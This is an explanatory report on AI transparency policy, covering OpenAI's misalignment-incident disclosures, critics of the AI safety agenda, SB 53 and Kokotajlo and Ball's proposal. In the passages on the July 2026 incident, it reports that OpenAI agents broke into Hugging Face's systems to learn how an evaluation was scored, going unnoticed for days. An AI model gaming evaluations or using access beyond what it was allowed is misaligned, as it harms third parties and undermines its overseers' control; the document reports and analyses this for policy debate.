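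These deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides which one applies, what counts as an incident, and when a case is too complicated for a quick report. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no formal standard for disclosure. Outsiders may not notice if OpenAI misses a deadline, because they don't know when the company found the problem.

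Even the dates of the first six cases are unclear. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Kanchwala dates the earliest case to October, about 11 months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI discovered an old incident late. Readers would then want to know how long its monitoring had missed the behaviour, as well as how quickly it published what it found.

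OpenAI itself cautioned that the six cases are individual examples and do not measure how often its models misbehave. The number of published incidents depends on how many occur, how many the company detects and how many it chooses to report. Two imaginary companies show how misleading the final number can be:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 20 | 100 |
| Incidents the company detects | 16 | 30 |
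| Incidents it publishes | 12 | 3 |

Company B has five times as many incidents as Company A, but readers see four times as many from Company A. Company A would look even worse if it improved its monitoring. A third-party evaluator with access to both companies' internal records could publish how many incidents each had detected, without revealing sensitive details. Those counts would still omit any incidents the companies had not detected.

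### Disclosure, truth and safety

All these counts record whether a developer has published something, which is much easier to establish than whether it is true. Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would count as a disclosure in any such index. Only a reader of the private report could learn that the company's best estimate was a speedup of almost exactly two times. The transparency index also gives a company credit for describing how it protects whistleblowers, but someone would have to ask the employees to find out whether the protection works.

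Showing that disclosure has made anyone safer is harder still. Researchers would have to compare harm before and after companies began to disclose more, and rule out other causes. Researchers attempted this with hospital records in the study of restaurant grades in Los Angeles, but better data later undermined their conclusion. For AI, they would first need consistent records of incidents, which a handful of cases chosen by one company can't provide.

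A low disclosure score is more informative than a high one. A company with a high score may have published claims that are false, trivial or impossible to check, so its documents still need careful reading. But if a company has published no safety results for a model, outsiders must either test the model themselves or take its safety on trust.

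## Why do some critics of the AI safety agenda put transparency first?

Many people who want AI companies to disclose more do not share the fears behind laws like SB 53. Some doubt that AI systems will escape human control. Others think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI companies already cause. Both groups often ask for transparency first, but they criticise the AI safety agenda, meaning the effort to prevent catastrophes through measures such as pauses in training, licences for developers and limits on open weights.

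### Who the critics are

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after their 2021 critique of large language models. They called the risks in the letter hypothetical and attributed the focus on them to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

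Gebru and colleagues mainly demanded "regulation that enforces transparency". Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Gebru and colleagues also wanted companies to be accountable for what their products generate, and wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering models' output.

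Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are friendlier to the technology. They expect AI to change society about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and to do it slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new tools. In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023, they complained that nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose an illness, or how often the answers were wrong. They asked companies to report four things about each kind of harmful output:

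- how the company defines and detects it
- how often it occurred in the period
- how the company enforces its rules against it, and whether that works
- what safeguards the company uses, and whether those work.

Narayanan and Kapoor look at how models are used because tests of a model alone can miss the danger. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they give the example of an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The model that writes it has no access to the attachment, so it could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters. They would use safety tests to learn what attackers can now do, and would have outsiders lead the tests, because a developer gains little from discovering a misuse it cannot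 prevent.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of these points but objects to the blanket rule because some protections work best inside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves made an exception for images of child abuse. The later experiments tested another protection inside the model by removing dangerous biology from training data.

In 2023, Mozilla organised a broader appeal, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed. It ends with the claim that "openness is an antidote, not a poison". The signatories included Narayanan, Bruce Schneier and the algorithmic-bias researcher Joy Buolamwini. Others worked for Meta and Mistral, which were publishing open weights, and for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These companies stood to lose business if governments restricted open models. The signatories admitted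 that they disagreed about how developers should release such models.

a16z invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in keeping their legal costs low. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, sets out the firm's position. He calls transparency "a laudable goal" but opposes most of the disclosure laws that states have proposed. He would accept a short fact sheet giving a model's release date, the date its training data ends, its languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to its terms of service and perhaps some standard benchmark scores. Developers could publish more if they wished.

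Perault thus invokes transparency mainly to argue for less regulation. His point about costs is sound despite his financial interest, because a start-up without a lawyer will find a complicated form harder to complete than Google will. But the objection is weaker against SB 53, which exempts small companies from most of its requirements.

### The argument they share

Apart from Perault, these critics rely on much the same reasoning, though none of them sets it out in full. It has four premises:

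1. People disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and neither side can soon prove the other wrong.
2. Transparency also serves people who have no view on the matter, including workers, artists, consumers, researchers and smaller competitors.
3. Its value does not depend on any forecast about AI.
4. Rules designed to prevent catastrophes, such as licences, can concentrate power.

Lawmakers should therefore begin with transparency.

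Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making the whole argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They connect the premises with the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, it should look for policies that people with different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false.

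They also reject the alternative of estimating the probability of a catastrophe and weighing it against the downsides of preventing one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. Nobody has comparable records or an exact model for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

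Narayanan and Kapoor instead sort policies by how they would turn out under each view of the future:

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligent AI is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Promoting competition and open models | Helps | May make AI harder to control |
| Licences and bans on open weights | Concentrates power and weakens society's defences | May help to contain AI |

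They call the policies in the top row "no regret" policies. The table compares only the direction of each policy's effect. A policy that helps in both cases may still be far too weak in one of them, so a safety advocate could agree with every cell in the table and still conclude that governments need the licences as well.

### The disagreement after the incidents of 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals "by far" the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argued that people would immediately shut down and redesign the robot if it tried to steal the paperclips, and that a system that took orders so literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

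The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supported only part of this reasoning. OpenAI's agents, pursuing the narrow goal of a good result in an evaluation, broke into Hugging Face's computers to learn how the scoring worked. Narayanan and Kapoor had been right that a failure of this kind would appear before anyone put such agents in charge of something vital, and OpenAI did investigate. But they had also assumed that someone would be watching the agents, and according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI did not notice the break-in for several days.

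The incident did not end the disagreement. Platformer's columnist, who discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes readers who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt or said that a program without intentions was nothing to worry about. The marketing theory is implausible, since the attack hurt a partner company and brought in the police. A company whose servers have been hacked has the same problem whether or not the program had intentions, though the objection is reasonable as a point about language.

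Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues more carefully that phrases such as "rogue agency" suggest a mind at work and draw attention away from the company that built the software. Writing in September, after the break-in and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could kill everyone within the decade, Sinha complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked popular discourse". Someone who shares this complaint has good reason to want a plain record of what the software did, which credentials it used and who was supposed to supervise it.

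Other critics have moved closer to the safety advocates. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote more than 13,000 words on the year's events and looked for "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities". Two months later they and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a research organisation. One of its aims is to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They take that possibility seriously, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

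So people still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but it has become harder to deny that AI agents sometimes do damaging things nobody told them to do. The critics Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

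If loss of control is speculative in this sense, developers have the best measurements of the risk. Anyone trying to show that the fear is groundless needs the same incident records and internal test results as someone trying to show that it is justified. This shared need is a stronger reason for disclosure than disagreement alone. But that argument is in some tension with another claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between the two camps.

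### Who gains from disclosure?

Social media offers some evidence that transparency can serve many groups at once. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) traces the history of social media transparency reports. In 2010, Google began publishing the number of government requests for information or content removal. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and 88 did in 2021.

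These reports were voluntary, and companies largely chose what to count. Voluntary reporting by the major platforms fell steeply after 2021. The EU's Digital Services Act then required large platforms to answer specific questions. X reported more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, and at most two each for Bulgarian, Hebrew, Polish and several other languages. This comparison was useful to users, campaigners and regulators, whatever they thought about the future of social media.

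But a particular disclosure usually helps only some of these groups. A list of the books in a model's training data helps novelists, but it doesn't show how well the company protects its weights from theft. An account of how AI agents work inside the company may help people who fear loss of control, but it gives the workers who label its data no information about their pay. Transparency helps all these groups only if the law requires companies to disclose the facts each group needs.

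### What each camp wants disclosed

The critics mostly ask what goes into a model and what happens once people use it, while safety advocates mostly ask what a model could do and how the developer would stop it from doing so. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. The advocates Transformer interviewed want test results, forecasts of risk over the coming months and years, and protection for whistleblowers. They also want developers to announce a breakthrough in a model's abilities when they notice it, without waiting for the release.

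The Foundation Model Transparency Index and SB 53 are good examples of the two lists. The index covers many of the critics' subjects, and SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk:

| Subject | Transparency index | SB 53 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | No | None |
| People paid to create data | Yes | No | None |
| Energy and water | Yes | No | None |
| How people use the model | Yes | Intended uses only | Slight |
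| Risk tests | Enough detail for others to repeat them | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Partial |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes, against catastrophic risks | Partial |
| Incidents | Whether the company discloses security incidents | Critical safety incidents, reported to the state in confidence | Partial |
| Whistleblowers | The company's policy | Legal protection for safety staff, and an internal channel at large developers | Partial |

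A company could comply fully with SB 53 without publishing anything about the first three subjects. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court. SB 53 goes further on the use of models inside the company, which matters much more to people who fear losing control of AI than to artists or consumers.

Other governments have left similar gaps. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues compared the index's original 100 questions with six government policies, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, and found that 57 appeared in none of them. So lawmakers who say they favour transparency have often left out much of what the critics mean by it.

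The camps' lists do meet in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor count incident reports, legal protection for researchers and protection for whistleblowers among their no-regret policies, and most safety advocates want the same. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they name transparency, auditing and safe harbours for safety research as common ground, and complain that the federal government has done nothing concrete about any of them. (A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a model in good faith.)

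### Does the case depend on a forecast?

Publishing how much energy an AI company uses, or how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice, is worth doing whether or not superintelligent AI ever arrives. The choice of what to disclose first depends more on what people expect from AI, because companies have limited staff to write the reports and regulators have limited staff to read them. Someone who expects AI to escape control within three years would ask those staff to examine unreleased models, while someone who expects decades of gradual change would ask them to study AI in hospitals, schools and workplaces.

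Narayanan and Kapoor also go too far when they call greater transparency "unconditionally helpful". They add that policymakers must balance the interests of companies and outsiders, but some disclosures, such as the transcript of a successful weapons test, would endanger people who belong to neither group. News of a new ability could also prompt a rival to hurry. How worrying this is depends on a forecast, since a faster race is much more frightening to someone who thinks it may end in disaster.

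These dangers barely apply to most of the information the critics want disclosed. For example, an attacker gains nothing from learning what a company pays its data workers. The main exception is Gebru and colleagues' demand for model architectures, because a detailed description could help a rival build a similar model.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish openness from transparency. They recommend promoting open models only "cautiously" and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. By their own reckoning, then, the no-regret argument for transparency fails for open weights, though a reader who accepts it can easily apply it there too. The Mozilla statement, by contrast, calls for openness, transparency and broad access together.

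An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of open models a new argument. Its defenders could not get enough help from the leading American models, because developers had limited those models' cybersecurity abilities at the Trump administration's insistence, so they turned to Chinese open models. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Nvidia has commercial reasons for favouring open models, but the defenders' need was real, even if a more capable open model might help hackers more.

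### Do safety rules concentrate power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think licences and similar limits would leave a few companies in control of powerful AI. Many products would then depend on the same models, and a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Only the employees of those companies could study the best models closely, so safety research would suffer. As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the rules.

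Their 2026 essay gives three signs of an "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

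The American government's actions in 2026 support this worry. Although Congress had passed no licensing law, officials restricted two Anthropic models and drew up a secret framework for reviewing others. They did this without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a licensing law might have included.

Power can also concentrate without safety rules. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Transparency rules can favour large companies too, as Perault argues, although a revenue threshold removes most of that problem.

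Even if licences concentrate power, they might be justified if they prevent a large enough disaster. Most people accept strict controls on enriched uranium for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nuclear controls work because uranium is scarce and hard to enrich, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that limiting access would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most, so they argue that governments should concentrate on preparing hospitals, schools and power grids for it.

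A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it well. The slow progress in patching the flaws that Mythos Preview found suggests that they often can't. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call to invest in defences, but it equally supports the case for a longer delay.

### When disclosure changes nothing

Suppose an illustrator learns from a company's published records that it trained a model on her work. To be paid, she still needs a copyright law that covers such use, a court that will hear her case and enough money to sue. The California report notes that transparency does not by itself provide redress. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues agree that transparency is "not an end unto itself", and note that critics have accused social media companies of using transparency reports as marketing.

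The more radical critics never thought disclosure would be enough. Gebru and colleagues asked for accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost when people misuse their models, but concede that there is no legal tool to make them do so. Perault's fact sheet, by contrast, would tell customers where a company has its headquarters but give them no new way to hold it responsible.

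### What a broad list can miss

A law written to serve everyone may also leave the most serious dangers unexamined. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can measure harmful use cheaply by checking a small sample of conversations. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives harmful legal advice in one conversation out of every 1,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations will contain about 100 cases, enough for a good estimate. If someone gets useful help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of every 10 million, the same sample has about a 1% chance of including even one case.

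The company would have to search all its conversations for signs of such a request and report any it found as individual incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting. But the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 happened while it was training and testing models, so a report on how customers use ChatGPT would not have included them.

Perault's fact sheet would not cover them either. He argues that forcing developers to predict safety risks would violate the First Amendment, and cites a case in which a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess online risks to children. The court applied the First Amendment even to disclosures that only the government would see. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI safety, confidential reports to the government might be as open to challenge as public ones. Reports of past incidents would be easier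 to defend because they state facts.

A law like SB 53 has the opposite gap, because it requires disclosure only about catastrophic risks. Requiring both kinds of disclosure would avoid the choice, but it would mean more documents to write and read.

### Kokotajlo and Ball's joint proposal

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53. The bill had divided people who work on AI policy, but a few weeks after the veto Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagreed about it, published a joint proposal. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and feared that AI might soon become uncontrollable. Ball was a policy analyst sceptical of heavy regulation who later advised the White House on AI.

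Ball and Kokotajlo's article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), appeared in TIME and on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They noted that some forecasters expected the next decade of AI to matter about as much as the invention of word processing, while others expected something like a new species more intelligent than people. A few companies held the best evidence about who was right, but they had largely stopped publishing their research. Without that evidence, Ball and Kokotajlo argued, the public might support harmful laws, or do nothing when a law was needed. Enormously powerful systems might even exist with only their makers and a few senior officials knowing about them, which the two considered incompatible with republican government.

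They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily. Two years later, SB 53 contains some of them:

| Measure | How it would work | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of new abilities | A developer tells the public when it first observes a major new ability, but not how it achieved it | No; the public report is due at release |
| Disclosure of a model's goals | A developer publishes the principles it trains a model to follow | No |
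| Publication of safety cases | A developer explains why its models, including internal ones, will not cause a catastrophe; it may redact secrets | Partly; frameworks and summaries |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report illegal conduct or extreme risks | Yes, mainly for safety staff |

The first measure addresses the objection that disclosure helps competitors. The developer would reveal that a model has an ability but not the method behind it, and a government institute could announce this without naming the company. That would hide who is ahead, though rivals would still learn that the ability is achievable. They might also guess which company it was, since there are only a handful of leading developers.

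Publishing a model's intended goals has a practical use that appeals to both camps. If a chatbot flatters a user who is making a terrible decision, outsiders need to know those goals to tell whether the company wanted that behaviour or failed to prevent it. Published goals also let researchers collect and study the failures. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought that people had a democratic right to know what principles such powerful systems were learning.

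Others have since made similar arguments. According to Transformer, Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of AI safety concerns, told the US Senate that independent oversight was "vital". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* starts from the critics' premise that views differ on whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. It concludes that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether they need further rules. Anthropic proposed that large developers publish their safety frameworks and a system card for each new model. A developer may prefer these duties to stricter ones, so Anthropic's support is weaker evidence of agreement than Ball and Kokotajlo's article.

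### What they still dispute

Ball and Kokotajlo did not settle their argument about SB 1047. Under their plan, no regulator would approve or reject a safety case. Scientists and the public would read it and comment, but the developer could ignore their comments. People who distrust regulators will see this as the plan's main attraction, but for someone who thinks a bad safety case could precede a disaster, the plan can only be a first step.

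The two camps also mean different things by deep transparency. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a proposal from the safety side, concerns who should see developers' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres. It would support a deal between the United States and China that each country could verify. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the effort to limit who can build powerful AI, and they regard the surveillance of data centres as part of it. They think such surveillance will become impractical as training gets cheaper. They want the public to know more about companies, and fear that monitoring on this scale would mostly give governments more control over who may do research.

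There is also no agreement about what evidence would justify stricter rules. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to be able to judge whether a law was needed, but they did not say what finding would show that it was. The break-in at Hugging Face provided a great deal of new evidence. Some safety advocates took the incident as proof that companies cannot control their models, while many sceptics saw it as an ordinary security failure by a careless company.
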